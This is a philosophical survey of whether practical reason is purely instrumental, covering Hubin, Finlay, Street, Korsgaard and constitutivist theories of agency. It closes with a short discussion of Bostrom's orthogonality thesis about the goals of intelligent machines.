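
If Hampton is right, instrumentalists must explain why people ought to take the means to their ends. Hubin suspects that Korsgaard, and Quinn in his example of the man who turns on radios, were really asking for the same explanation. Hubin sets out their worry as three claims that a Humean might be tempted to accept together.

1. Practical reason endorses a thing only because it serves someone's ends.
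2. Ends cannot give people reasons to take the means unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. Ultimate ends are, in themselves, beyond rational evaluation.

Anyone who accepts all three claims must conclude that practical reason endorses nothing. Suppose the woman who intends to shop wants groceries so that she can cook, and wants to cook so that her children will eat well, which she wants for its own sake. Practical reason cannot endorse her children's eating well as a means, because it serves no further end of hers, and it cannot endorse that end on its merits if ultimate ends are beyond evaluation. She therefore has no reason for the end and, by the claim about ends and means, no reason to cook, shop or get on her bike.

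A Humean who thinks that people sometimes have reasons must therefore reject or reinterpret part of the argument. If he says that reason can endorse ultimate ends on their merits, he concedes the dispute to Korsgaard. Hubin instead holds that an end can give someone a reason to take the means even if there is no reason to have that end.

### Ends with no reasons behind them

Hubin models his account on legal positivism, the view that law is entirely a product of human activity. Suppose a driver asks whether her parking fine is legally valid. A lawyer might tell her that a council bylaw authorises the fine, a statute authorises the bylaw, and Parliament enacted the statute. If she then asks which law makes Parliament's enactments law, the lawyer may have no higher law to cite.

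Hans Kelsen, a leading positivist, called the rule at the end of such a chain the *Grundnorm*, or basic norm. He thought it had to be valid if it was to make other laws valid, and that its validity is presupposed. H. L. A. Hart, another positivist, thought there was nothing to presuppose. He held that every legal system has a "rule of recognition", which people accept as the test of what counts as law. Other laws are valid if they pass the test, but the rule of recognition is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared it to the metal bar in Paris that served as the standard for the metre, since nobody could sensibly ask whether that bar was the correct length.

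For Hubin, a person's ultimate ends play the role of the rule of recognition. To call an action *rationally advisable* for someone is just to say it is suitably related to what she values for its own sake. What she values is a brute fact about her psychology, and is in itself neither advisable nor inadvisable. In this sense, the woman ought to get on her bike even if there is no reason for her to want her children to eat well.

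Humeans can answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that an end can give us reasons to take the means even if we have no reason to pursue the end. Things often have a property because of their relation to something that lacks it. For example, a man can be the king's cousin although the king is not his own cousin. The claim that ends need reasons behind them looks obvious if we assume that ends transmit reasons to means, since an end cannot transmit a reason it lacks.

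Hubin concedes that when he calls an action rationally advisable, he means only that it best promotes the agent's ends, and he isn't recommending it. He would urge people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi party to act *against* their reasons in this sense. Legal reasons are similar, in that someone can recognise a legal reason to do something and rightly think it unimportant in deciding what to do, as a clerk might if the law ordered him to inform on his neighbours. Judgments of rational advisability, Hubin says, "do not address the question of how to act, simpliciter", but give advice from one perspective among several.

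Hampton accused naturalists of relying on objective authority, and an instrumentalist who claims as little as Hubin does can deny the charge. But claiming so little also leaves Hubin with less to say to the guest on the windowsill. He can point out that the guest is acting against his own values, even given his own beliefs about the fire and the window, and that this is a special kind of practical error. If the guest replies that he has no interest in errors of that kind, Hubin has no further argument, and he admits that "disinterest cannot be refuted."

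We may still wonder why this perspective should be called rational. We could call an action *neighbourly advisable* if it best promotes the ends of the person next door. There would be facts about neighbourly advisability, but nobody would call Howard irrational for ignoring them when he refuses his injections. Hubin answers that people have a special relationship to a perspective built from their own values, and he argues elsewhere that this gives claims about rational advisability a special motivational status. That explains why people usually want such advice, but not why someone unmoved by it is at fault.

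Because the account is modest, it is also less of a threat to morality. On Hubin's view, a person whose ends are better served by cruelty may make no mistake of reason in being cruel, but that is rather like saying that the person breaks no law. It leaves open whether to be cruel, and Hubin says that Humeans should not deny that we can evaluate actions from other perspectives.

### Carroll's Tortoise and practical inference

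Peter Railton and James Dreier go further and argue that the instrumental principle has a status that an ordinary end or norm could not have. Both rely on a practical version of Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise.

The Tortoise refuses to apply *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", so Achilles could add premises forever without getting him to conclude "Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a practical version, in which adding ends is equally useless. If the guest on the windowsill never takes the means to his ends, he will not go through the window even if he also wants to be rational.

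Railton uses this regress against a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He thinks her question shows that she is already committed to instrumental rationality, because she is asking whether complying would advance her ends. She might reply that being instrumentally rational is only one of her ends, which she could drop like any other. Railton answers that it cannot be just another end, or she would be in the guest's position.

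The sceptic can accept that instrumental rationality is a disposition or capacity she applies to her ends, which avoids the regress, and still ask why she should exercise it. As Ralph Wedgwood has objected, having a capacity does not stop anyone from asking this. A man who can nurse a grudge for decades can still wonder whether he should. It is also doubtful that the sceptic must be asking what would advance her ends. When Kolodny and Raz ask what reason people have to be coherent, they would accept a reason of any kind.

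Dreier argues that accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of being receptive to reasons at all. I can normally give you a reason to believe Q by getting you to believe P and "if P, then Q". This does not work on the Tortoise, who accepts both premises but refuses to infer Q. Similarly, he argues, we cannot give reasons to someone who refuses to reason from ends to means. Dreier takes this to support the conclusion that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as endorsing the desire-based reasons thesis.

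That conclusion does not follow, because reasoning from ends to means can be necessary for working out what to do without being the source of the reason to do it. Ruth, who wanted to fetch tablets for a stranger in pain, could not have worked out that she should go upstairs for the car key without such reasoning, but her reason for going may still have been the stranger's pain and had nothing to do with her desires.

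Troy Jollimore tested Dreier's inference by applying it to belief. If it were sound, we should presumably also conclude that people have reason to believe Q only if they are disposed to reach it by *modus ponens*. But the Tortoise has good grounds for the premises, so he seems to have an excellent reason to believe the conclusion he refuses to draw, even though he fails to respond to that reason. The fire may likewise give the guest a reason to leave even if he doesn't respond to it.

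Korsgaard uses the same regress for a different purpose, to argue against the realist, who holds that it is simply a fact that people ought to be coherent. A sceptic can ask why she ought to apply that fact to what she does. If the realist answers that it is also a fact that she ought to apply the first one, she can ask why she ought to apply the second. The realist may reply that she has not understood what normative facts are, since they just are requirements to act. Because the same regress is used to support both Dreier's conclusion and Korsgaard's, it probably establishes something more limited than either. It shows that accepting premises, ends or facts is not enough for reasoning, and that a person must also move from them to a conclusion or an intention. The instrumental principle is special in that respect, but so is *modus ponens*, and nobody infers from this that logic is the only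 thing we have reason to believe.

### Finlay's requirements without a general norm

Stephen Finlay gives up the instrumental norm that Railton and Dreier defend. *Against All Reason?* finds that none of the versions proposed by Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard passes both of his tests, reasonable expectation and possible violation.

The tests could conflict. Suppose the norm is to take the means that are *in fact* necessary. The guest could break it if smoke hid the window from him and he waited by the door, but we could hardly expect him to use an exit he had no way of knowing about. If the norm is instead to take the means one *believes* necessary, it seems reasonable to expect anyone to follow it, but then it is unclear whether anyone can break it.

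Finlay's theory of desire makes this doubtful. Summarising his paper *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay (2022) analyses desiring an end as being motivated towards making it so, and analyses that motivation as mental activity aimed at bringing the end about. On this analysis, if the guest gave no thought to escaping and felt no pull towards the window, he would not desire to live. Finlay concludes that desiring an end partly consists in being motivated towards what one believes to be the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him as defending the view that means-end incoherence is conceptually impossible.

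Finlay accepts something close to the result that Korsgaard treated as a refutation of Humeans. He agrees with her that a norm nobody can break is not a norm, but he rejects the instrumental norm rather than the Humean view.

Finlay's theory of desire doesn't rule out means-end incoherence, though. Howard may be strongly motivated to have the injection as he sits in the waiting room, and walk out anyway. Being motivated towards a means is not the same as intending it, so he can still be means-end incoherent. Finlay would need the stronger claim that anyone who does not intend the means has stopped intending the end, and people who panic or procrastinate seem to be counterexamples.

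Finlay proposes that, instead of there being a general norm, each desire for an end gives rise to its own requirement to pursue the means. Howard is required to have the injection because he wants to live, and to leave because he wants to avoid the needle. It may still be true that everyone ought to take the means to their ends, but this generalisation only summarises the separate requirements and does not explain them. Hampton would ask why desires should give rise to requirements at all.

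Finlay (2009), in *Oughts and Ends*, offers a theory of what such requirements are. His example is a man called Max who is trying to avoid the police:

In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd.

Finlay thinks this "ought" is the one in "it ought to rain tomorrow", which he explains in terms of probability. The words "in order to" tie it to an end. The analysis is easiest to follow with "must", where "p must be so in order that e comes about" means that p is so in every possible world in which e comes about and the relevant circumstances hold. The guest goes through the window in every version of the evening that ends with him alive, so he must go through it in order to live. "Ought" is weaker than "must" and picks out the best available means. If slipping out of the back door is more likely to work for Max than using the crowd, he ought to use the back door.

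On this theory, it never follows from an instrumental "ought" that someone simply ought to take the means. It is also true that in order to be *arrested*, Max ought not to mingle with the crowd. This does not conflict with the claim about avoiding arrest, because the two claims concern different ends. Similarly, in order to stay in power, the ruler ought to kill his rival, but it does not follow that he simply ought to do so, even though he intends to stay in power. Finlay counts it as an advantage that he reaches this result without rewriting the claim that Max ought to take the means, whereas defenders of wide scope turn that claim into a requirement that Max could also meet by giving up his end.

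But a detective could use the sentence about Max to decide where to look for him, without supposing that it gives Max any reason to hide. For Finlay, desire distinguishes advice to Max from a clue about where he will be. He holds that a reason is important for a person only if it connects with that person's own motivation. He also doubts that it is coherent to ask which "ought" to obey, all things considered, when morality and self-interest conflict. He suggests that the best substitute is to ask which is more important for the person, and this depends on what the person is disposed to care about.

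If we extend that suggestion to Howard, living may well be more important for him than avoiding the needle, and we can then say that he is neglecting it. To say that he is going *wrong*, we would have to add that people ought to do what is more important for them, which again looks like a general norm. If Finlay refuses to add this, he faces much the same problem as Hubin, because he can describe the mismatch between Howard's concerns and his conduct but can't say why Howard ought to make the two match.

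### Street on what valuing involves

Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, tries to close that gap by examining what it is to value something. According to Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, constructivists think that value is a construction of the attitude of valuing. A thing is valuable if its value follows from within the point of view of a creature that already values things. Humean constructivists add that what follows depends on what the creature happens to value. Street would therefore reinterpret the claim that ultimate ends are beyond rational evaluation. On her view, we cannot assess a person's values from outside every evaluative point of view, but we can assess each of them by the standards that the person's other values set.

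Street thinks that the instrumental principle is part of what it is to value something. A dialogue by James Skidmore suggests why. A man announces that he is spending the weekend at the ocean. The last bus leaves in an hour, and he knows of no other way to get there. He hates buses and isn't going to take it, yet he keeps talking about how wonderful it will be to relax on the beach. After a while we begin to doubt that going to the ocean is his end at all, rather than thinking that he is mistaken about how to reach it. If valuing an end already involves seeing a reason to take the means, we do not need an external norm to explain why the means matter to someone who values the end.

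On this view, people can still be mistaken about their reasons. The woman who wants her children to eat well may not have noticed that the shop closes at six, and so may not realize that her own values give her a reason to leave now. The guest on the windowsill is a harder case. If he sees that he has every reason to go through the window but stays where he is, he has judged his reasons correctly. Street has explained why he has reason to go, but his failure to go needs a further explanation.

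Kantians have a more direct objection. Korsgaard has argued that every agent must value her own humanity, and Street asks what this "must" means. If it expresses a normative truth that holds independently of what anyone values, constructivists cannot consistently appeal to it. If it expresses only a conceptual truth, it gives nobody a reason. It is a conceptual truth that a parent must have a child, for example, but a childless man is not failing as a parent, because he is not one.

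A Kantian can ask Street the same question about her principle that if you value an end, you must see a reason to take the means. Street cannot treat this principle as an independent normative truth either. If she says that it is a conceptual truth which nevertheless gives valuers reasons, then truths about what it is to be an agent might give agents reasons too. Some things, such as being alive, are also means to any end. By Street's own principle, everyone who has an end has a reason to secure them, so some reasons do not depend on which ends a person has. On this argument, Street must either keep the instrumental principle and become a Kantian constructivist, or reject it and become a sceptic about reasons in general.

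The comparison between the two uses of "must" is fair, and Street cannot dismiss the Kantian's claims merely because they are conceptual. But she can keep the instrumental principle without becoming a Kantian. A reason to stay alive that comes from having ends is only as good as those ends, and lasts only as long as achieving them requires staying alive. For example, a man planning his own death has to stay alive only until he carries out the plan. Humeans can accept such reasons while denying that everyone has a reason to value humanity. Street even accepts that a fully coherent Caligula could have reason to torture people. To refute her, Kantians would have to show that valuing anything commits a person to more than taking the means to it.

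### Whether instrumentalism is the default view

Thomas Schmidt has argued that we are not entitled to hold instrumentalism by default, so Humeans have to defend their view just as Kantians do. Humeans often write as though only Kantians had something to prove. This can seem right because nearly everyone accepts that people ought to take the means to their ends, and Kantians add further requirements.

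He seems right, because instrumentalists also add a claim of their own, that the instrumental principle is the *only* requirement of practical reason, which their opponents deny. Accepting the principle does not by itself justify claiming that there are no other requirements. Someone who accepts the principle but has no opinion about whether ends can be irrational is not yet an instrumentalist.

An instrumentalist might argue from economy that we should not believe in more norms than we need. This argument works even better for a nihilist, who thinks that there are no reasons for action and so needs no norms. *Practical Nihilism* describes Korsgaard as arguing against both views. She invites instrumentalists to agree that any argument for moving from nihilism to instrumentalism can be converted into an argument for accepting categorical reasons too. But for every reason an instrumentalist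 has for not accepting categorical reasons, a nihilist has a matching reason for not accepting instrumentalism.

The parallel is close on the question of authority. If the instrumentalist asks the Kantian what could make moral norms binding on people who do not care about them, the nihilist can ask the instrumentalist the same thing about the norm that the guest ignores. An instrumentalist could answer, as Hubin does, that he claims no such authority for instrumental norms. But a moralist can be equally modest and say that helping strangers is *morally advisable*, meaning only that it is suitably related to certain moral standards, while granting that people are free to find this uninteresting.

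Not every argument converts so easily. Against the nihilist, an instrumentalist can point to the guest, whose intention to live is bound to fail unless he intends to use the window. But a man who cares nothing for strangers and leaves one to drown need not have any intention that is bound to fail in this way. The Kantian has to find some other fault in him, and the instrumentalist has to give some reason to think he has none.

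## Whether being an agent commits one to particular ends

Constitutivists derive norms or aims of action from what it is to be an agent or to act. The more ambitious of them think some of these aims concern other people. If they are right, a man who lets a stranger drown has failed as an agent, whatever he wanted.

Their argument usually follows this pattern.

1. Some activities have a constitutive aim or standard, which people must have or be subject to if they are to count as engaging in the activity.
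2. Acting is such an activity.
3. Anyone engaged in an activity with a constitutive aim has reason to do what achieves it.
4. People cannot opt out of acting.
5. So everyone who acts has reason to do what achieves the constitutive aim of action, whatever else they want.

### Chess, houses and getaway drivers

In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) explains constitutive aims with the example of chess. If two people move the pieces according to the rules but neither is trying to win or draw, they are not playing chess. Players can have other aims too, and may delay checkmate to prolong a pleasant game, but they must make some effort to achieve it.

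A father who plays chess to lose so that his daughter can win looks like a counterexample to the claim that playing chess involves aiming to win. Katsafanas replies that the father is playing a more complicated variant of chess, in which a further aim overrules the usual one. This reply preserves the claim, but it suggests a similar reply on behalf of people who lack whatever aim philosophers assign to action. Perhaps they are engaged in a variant of acting, in which case philosophers who defend such an aim must explain what is wrong with the variant.

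A constitutive standard also has to allow for bad instances. Korsgaard's example is a house, which has to provide shelter. A builder takes on that standard when he sets out to build a house. If his roof leaks, he has failed by that standard but has still built a house. The result is not a house only if it gives no shelter at all, like a pile of bricks. Fix (2019), in *Two sorts of constitutivism*, explains such cases by saying that a property can be essential to a kind of thing even though some members of the kind lack it. Keeping out the rain could be essential to houses as a kind, even though this house leaks.

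The third premise needs more defence than it may seem to. If every aim gave people reason to pursue it, the ruler who aims to stay in power would have a reason to kill his rival, which is the bootstrapping that wide-scope requirements were meant to prevent. A constitutivist could say that only aims people cannot give up provide reasons, but then the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Kantians such as Korsgaard avoid relying on aims by arguing that action commits people to certain principles.

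The second premise is the hardest to establish, because actions as different as robbing a shop and deciding to take a nap would have to share an aim. Katsafanas warns against establishing it by definition. If we defined driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, every driver would have reason to stop at red lights, but only because of how we defined driving. A getaway driver who ignores red lights is obviously still driving. A constitutivist argument is most interesting if it starts from a thin account of action that everyone accepts and still reaches a substantial conclusion.

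On the thinnest account, to act is simply to bring something about. Some philosophers try to derive just the instrumental principle from this, which would suit an instrumentalist. Only theories that derive something more might trouble an instrumentalist.

### Self-understanding and the will to power

David Velleman starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves. He explains this by saying that they want to know what they are doing, form expectations about what they will do, and then act as they expect. A man who wants coffee and pours himself a cup knows what he is doing, but he would be baffled to find himself pouring the whole pot down the sink. His desire to know what he is doing therefore inclines him to pour a cup. Velleman holds that this desire lies behind every action and is part of what makes it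 an action. He concludes that action constitutively aims at self-understanding, and that everyone has reason to do what helps them understand what they are doing.

Anscombe's observation does not itself imply this conclusion. Velleman adds the aim to explain the observation, but there is a simpler explanation. The man may know that he is going to get coffee just because he has decided to, whether or not he wants to understand himself.

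Even if Velleman is right, self-understanding does not require much. Kant's poisoner, for example, knows exactly why he is buying poison. Velleman himself claims only that his theory supports norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

Katsafanas argues for two constitutive aims. The first is to be active in what one does, which means approving of one's action in a way that would survive learning more about one's motives. A woman who deliberately snubs an old friend may achieve this, but she may not if she keeps avoiding him because of an anxiety she hasn't noticed. As Katsafanas says, this aim implies very little by itself, because it leaves open what people approve of.

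The other aim Katsafanas proposes, which he takes from Nietzsche, has more content. Nietzsche thought that people act from drives, each of which moves them to a characteristic kind of activity. No particular object satisfies a drive for good, so it keeps leading people to new objects. Katsafanas argues that it also leads them to new obstacles, so that everyone who acts aims partly at meeting and overcoming resistance. Nietzsche called this aim the will to power. Katsafanas says that in writing his chapter he aimed both to write it and to do so in a way that gave him difficulties to overcome.

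This content comes from a theory of human motivation, not from the idea of action. A creature without such drives could still decide to fetch coffee and fetch it. It is also doubtful that the theory is true of everything people do. Hunger makes people look for food day after day, but a hungry man who finds the fridge full is not disappointed that food was easy to get.

### The unity of an agent

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard starts from her claim that people's actions are really produced by whichever desire is strongest, unless they act on principles they would apply again in relevantly similar circumstances. At this stage, acting on such principles is all she means by following the categorical imperative. She distinguishes this from the moral law, which tells people to act only on principles that all rational beings could follow together in a workable cooperative system.

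*Practical reason and the unity of agency* questions even the modest first step, using an example from Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers and sides with her desire to keep the child. She need not think that other mothers should do the same, or that she should do so again with another child. Yet it would be very odd to say that she has not acted, because the decision is so clearly her own.

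To get from the categorical imperative to the moral law, Korsgaard has to show that moral principles unify a person better than other principles do. She illustrates disunity with a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. On the way he sees an interesting book in a shop window, but before he can look at it a friend invites him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a beer and is in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks he gets nothing done because his principle is to do whatever he most wants at the time.

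But Jeremy follows that principle all evening. The critical notice also points out that a just person could have an evening like his. Suppose the book is a rare edition that Jeremy's father would love, and that Jeremy is in love with his friend. He could then have had a good reason for every decision and still ended up at home with a headache. Korsgaard regards a tyrant who lets nothing distract him from pursuing power as even less unified than Jeremy, so she cannot equate unity with getting things done.

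Every agent needs enough unity for what she does to count as her own action, but it does not follow that she needs whatever unity only moral principles can provide. As *Practical reason and the unity of agency* observes, Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, but this does not make it defective. Korsgaard's argument depends on the premise that only one kind of principle *fully* unifies an agent, and the idea of acting does not by itself support that premise.

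Korsgaard offered another argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She claims that people get their reasons from how they think of themselves, for example as a nurse or a mother. As reflective beings, they cannot act without reasons, so they need some such conception of themselves. Anyone who takes any of these reasons seriously must therefore value her own humanity, meaning her nature as a reflective being who needs reasons to act.

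Street replies that we can justify each of our values by appealing to other values, without needing anything further to justify them all. A nurse might justify working nights by her patients' needs, and justify caring about her patients by the value she puts on kindness, without mentioning her own humanity. Valuing something also doesn't seem to commit people to valuing whatever makes them able to value it. A man may love football only because he grew up next to a stadium, and see nothing good about having grown up there. Korsgaard accepts that the argument shows at most that each person must value her *own* humanity. She needs a further argument to show that people must value anyone else's.

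### Helping and not interfering

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Michael Smith (2013) tries to derive ends that concern other people from an account of agency that a Humean could accept. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's point that some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. Toasters can be better or worse as toasters because of what they are for, whereas no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. Smith thinks agents are like toasters in this respect. An agent can know the world and satisfy its desires in it, so an ideal agent would have and exercise both capacities to the highest degree.

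The capacity to satisfy one's desires can conflict with the capacity to know the world. Suppose a widower wants above all to believe that his wife was faithful. An ideal satisfier of desires would believe it whether or not it was true, while an ideal knower would believe it only if it was true. Smith concludes that the Humean picture of an ideal agent is incoherent, and that the best repair is to give ideal agents certain further desires.

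1. An ideal agent has an overriding desire not to interfere with his own present knowledge of the world.
2. To be ideal now, he must also do what he can now to remain ideal, so he also wants to preserve his capacity for knowledge and not to interfere with it later.
3. He has the same desires about his capacity to satisfy his desires.
4. He has no more direct control now over what he will later believe and want than over what other people believe and want, so it would be arbitrary to care only about his own capacities.
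5. So every ideal agent wants to help others have these capacities and not to interfere with their use of them.

Many ordinary moral requirements would follow. For example, if a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it, he has given her a false belief and spoiled her chance of spending the evening as she wanted.

The fourth step brings in other people, and Smith's account of what it is to be good of a kind does not support it. A good toaster does not help other toasters, and a tennis player, one of his own examples, is good if she reliably wins, which her opponents do not want. A person's later self also differs from a stranger in a way that bears on agency. A woman who plans to shop tomorrow relies on her later self, not on a stranger, to carry out the plan. Michael Bukowski has objected that Smith defends neither the symmetry between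 later selves and other people nor the assumption that an ideal agent must be disposed to remain ideal.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that ideal reasoners would all end up wanting the same things for their own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says he now thinks that argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments and make their own beliefs and desires as coherent as they can. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, and Smith could not say which of them was reasoning from bad premises without already assuming what is desirable.

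Smith's new argument is that an ideal agent should not depend on luck, but should do what he has most reason to do across a wide range of circumstances. Smith thinks a Humean ideal agent is too fragile for this, because the agent's later self may want something else and undo his work, and other people may get in his way. If ideal agents all want to help and not to interfere, and live among other ideal agents, each of them is more secure. Smith concludes that this conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one, though he leaves the argument that it is the best for another occasion.

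An agent's desire not to interfere protects his neighbours' projects rather than his own. He therefore has reason to hope that his neighbours are considerate, but being inconsiderate himself does not make him a defective agent. Smith can reply that he is describing an ideal for all agents, and that they are most secure if they all have these desires. That may show that they would make a better community, but not that each of them would be better at acting, since each agent's added security comes from how the others behave.

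*Not a Good Fix* (2023) raises a different problem for theories of this type. If the nature of a kind fixes what is good, the standard does not vary, so the paper argues that constitutivists cannot explain how values change or why people disagree about them. Smith could reply that people may still disagree about what helping others involves, but the more disagreement he allows, the less his standard settles.

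### Asking for a reason to be an agent

David Enoch argued in 2006 that even if one of these derivations worked, it would not explain why anyone has reason to pursue the constitutive aim. In *Constitutivism*, he describes the view as promising to account for practical reasons, and perhaps morality, without metaphysical trouble, but he thinks it leaves this unexplained.

Enoch thinks that the aim of agency gives people reasons only if they have reason to be agents. Likewise, the aim of checkmate gives a chess player a reason only if she has reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, she should leave, however good her next move would be. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the constitutive aim of agency. If Korsgaard told the shmagent that he cannot act without aiming to constitute himself, he would answer that he is "perfectly happy performing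 shmactions". He is like someone who plays a variant of chess and wants to know what is wrong with it.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. People exercise agency in everything they do intentionally, including leaving a game. They also exercise it when they consider whether something is worth doing, so nobody can put agency aside to think about whether to go on being an agent, the way a chess player can leave the board to think about whether to go on playing. So if the shmagent really takes part in an argument about reasons, he is not as indifferent to agency as he says. Velleman likewise argues that anyone who lacked the constitutive aim would not be engaged in practical reasoning, and so could not ask for reasons to act.

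Enoch answers that being unable to stop doing something does not give you a reason to do it. Suppose guards make a prisoner play chess all day, and he cannot help trying to win. Each position still has a correct move, but he may have no reason to care about making it.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) defends constitutivism without claiming that agency is inescapable. People escape it every night by falling asleep. Escaping it may require an action, such as taking a pill, but leaving an office also requires doing something in the office. Following Velleman, Silverstein distinguishes two questions someone might mean by "Why be an agent?"

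An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain an agent, as a soldier might when he considers throwing himself on a grenade. Silverstein thinks that the norms of agency settle this question. They might even favour giving up agency. If action aimed at pleasure, for example, people might get more pleasure by not pursuing it, and that aim would then give them reason to stop.

The other question is whether something that is not an agent has reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only agents can act for reasons, and so only they have reasons to act. A sleeping man, for example, cannot wake up for a reason. Saying that shmagents have reasons for "shmaction" doesn't help, just as calling what rocks do "raction" wouldn't show that rocks have reasons. In Silverstein's view, a reason for action just is a consideration suitably related to the constitutive aim of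 action, so nobody needs a further reason to care about that aim.

This is convincing if being an agent means only being able to act for reasons, but less convincing if agency has to include one of the more substantial aims. Imagine a woman who considers her options, makes plans and carries them out, but has no interest in overcoming resistance. According to Katsafanas's theory, she lacks at least one aim of action, but she can still ask what she has reason to do and why she should start looking for difficulties.

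Silverstein could point out that Enoch promised to accept the constitutivist's account of action for the sake of argument, and that there could be no such woman if the account is right. This is a fair criticism of Enoch, but the constitutivist still has to defend the account, and the woman seems possible. Ferrero avoids the problem by relying only on people's general capacity to respond to reasons and ask for them, and he does not try to derive any substantive norms from it. The less a constitutivist includes in agency, the harder it is to make sense of someone who lacks it but still asks for reasons, but the fewer ends agency can commit people to.

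### Caligula's reasons

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for its own sake, above everything else. This Caligula has no false beliefs or conflicting values, and he always takes the means to his ends. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people, since none of his other values counts against it. She adds that he would be far stranger than any real tyrant, because a real tyrant would almost certainly care about other things that his cruelty damages.

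A constitutivist has to show that Caligula is an agent but a bad one. Denying that he is an agent is implausible, because he lays plans, bribes guards and waits for his chance. And even if the denial were true, the norms of agency would then not apply to him.

Caligula is not a bad agent by Velleman's standard, because he fully understands what he is doing and why. He doesn't seem to be a bad agent by Katsafanas's standard either. He approves of his cruelty and might still approve if he knew everything about its origins, and if he needs resistance, he can choose victims who are hard to catch. He falls short of Smith's ideal only if ideal agents must want to help others, and his example makes that doubtful.

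Korsgaard answers that reasons must be public, meaning that one person's reasons have force for other people too. She imagines two people who want the same object. If reasons are private, each can think he has a reason to shoot the other, admit that the other has the same reason to shoot him, and try to shoot first. Caligula could similarly admit that anyone who loved torture as he does would have reason to torture *him*. But if reasons are public, his victims' reasons to avoid pain are reasons for him as well.

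Korsgaard argues that reasons are public because people need public reasons to stay unified over time. Her main example is Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who plans to give the estates he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative, so he signs a contract, revocable only by his wife, to give the estates away, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard says that he treats his future reasons as obstacles and is therefore at war with himself.

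*Practical reason and the unity of agency* answers with a variation on the case. Suppose the nobleman thinks that each nobleman has reason to give his estates to his own serfs. This is a private reason, but it still lets him judge that his older self will be wrong to keep the land. Even a virtuous person with good evidence that she will become corrupt might have a duty to plan against her future self. So some conflicts with one's future self do not come from thinking of reasons as private, and public reasons would not prevent them.

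Caligula expects to enjoy torture as much at sixty as at thirty, so, unlike the nobleman, he can trust his later self to carry out his plans. He can be unified over time because he and his later self share an end, but that gives him no reason to share his victims' ends.

If reasons are public and Caligula's enjoyment gave him a reason to torture people, his victims would also have some reason to help him. Korsgaard would reply that his enjoyment never gave him a reason, because his victims could not share it. But this assumes that everyone must be able to share a reason, and Caligula would need to be given an argument for that.

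### How thin the constitutive aims are

Taking the means to one's ends is the strongest candidate for being part of agency. Someone can fail to do it once and still be an agent, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. But if her behaviour never aimed at bringing about what she intended, it is hard to see what would make it action. Being able to find things out seems almost as basic, since people need to know something about the world to choose means. Some consistency among intentions may be necessary too.

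Another candidate is acting for the sake of something one sees as good. Wallace's book-burner looks like a counterexample, because he does not believe that what he is doing is good. Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, interprets claims of this kind as claims about the nature of a capacity, and argues that this explains both how such cases are possible and why they seem odd. Even if he is right that action is connected with the good in this way, that does not settle what people must see as good, and Caligula could see torture as good.

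Hanson (2024) argues in *How and When to be a Constitutivist* that constitutivism suits norms for belief better than moral norms. There is some reason to expect this. If belief aims at truth, Kant's doctor and poisoner both succeed as believers when they correctly believe that a certain dose is fatal. But their actions succeed under different conditions, because the doctor is trying to keep his patient alive and the poisoner is trying to kill his victim.

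In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard herself says that the general principle of taking the means does not require any particular action. People could not pursue effectiveness as an end by itself, because they would have nothing to be effective at. Caligula meets the standard of effectiveness by keeping his instruments sharp.

So an instrumentalist can accept the most defensible form of constitutivism and use it to respond to Hampton. The guest intends to live, and taking the means to an end is part of pursuing it, so he ought to go through the window whether or not he wants to be rational. He could still ask why he should be an agent, but Silverstein's reply is most convincing here, because it is hard to imagine anyone asking for reasons to act without having ends and some capacity to pursue them.

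## Whether the arguments give capable optimizers particular ends

If reason requires everyone to have certain ends, we might expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to adopt them. A machine bound to become benevolent as it became more intelligent would be much less dangerous than one that could become more intelligent without changing its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we cannot count on greater intelligence to change a machine's goals in this way. He proposed the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

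### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible. Instrumentalism, which is easily confused with it, concerns what reason requires of agents. Bostrom illustrates the difference with Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but points out that the man might still be brilliant at planning. So even if Korsgaard is right that a fully rational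 agent must have certain ends, an agent could fall short of full rationality and still be extremely good at achieving its ends.

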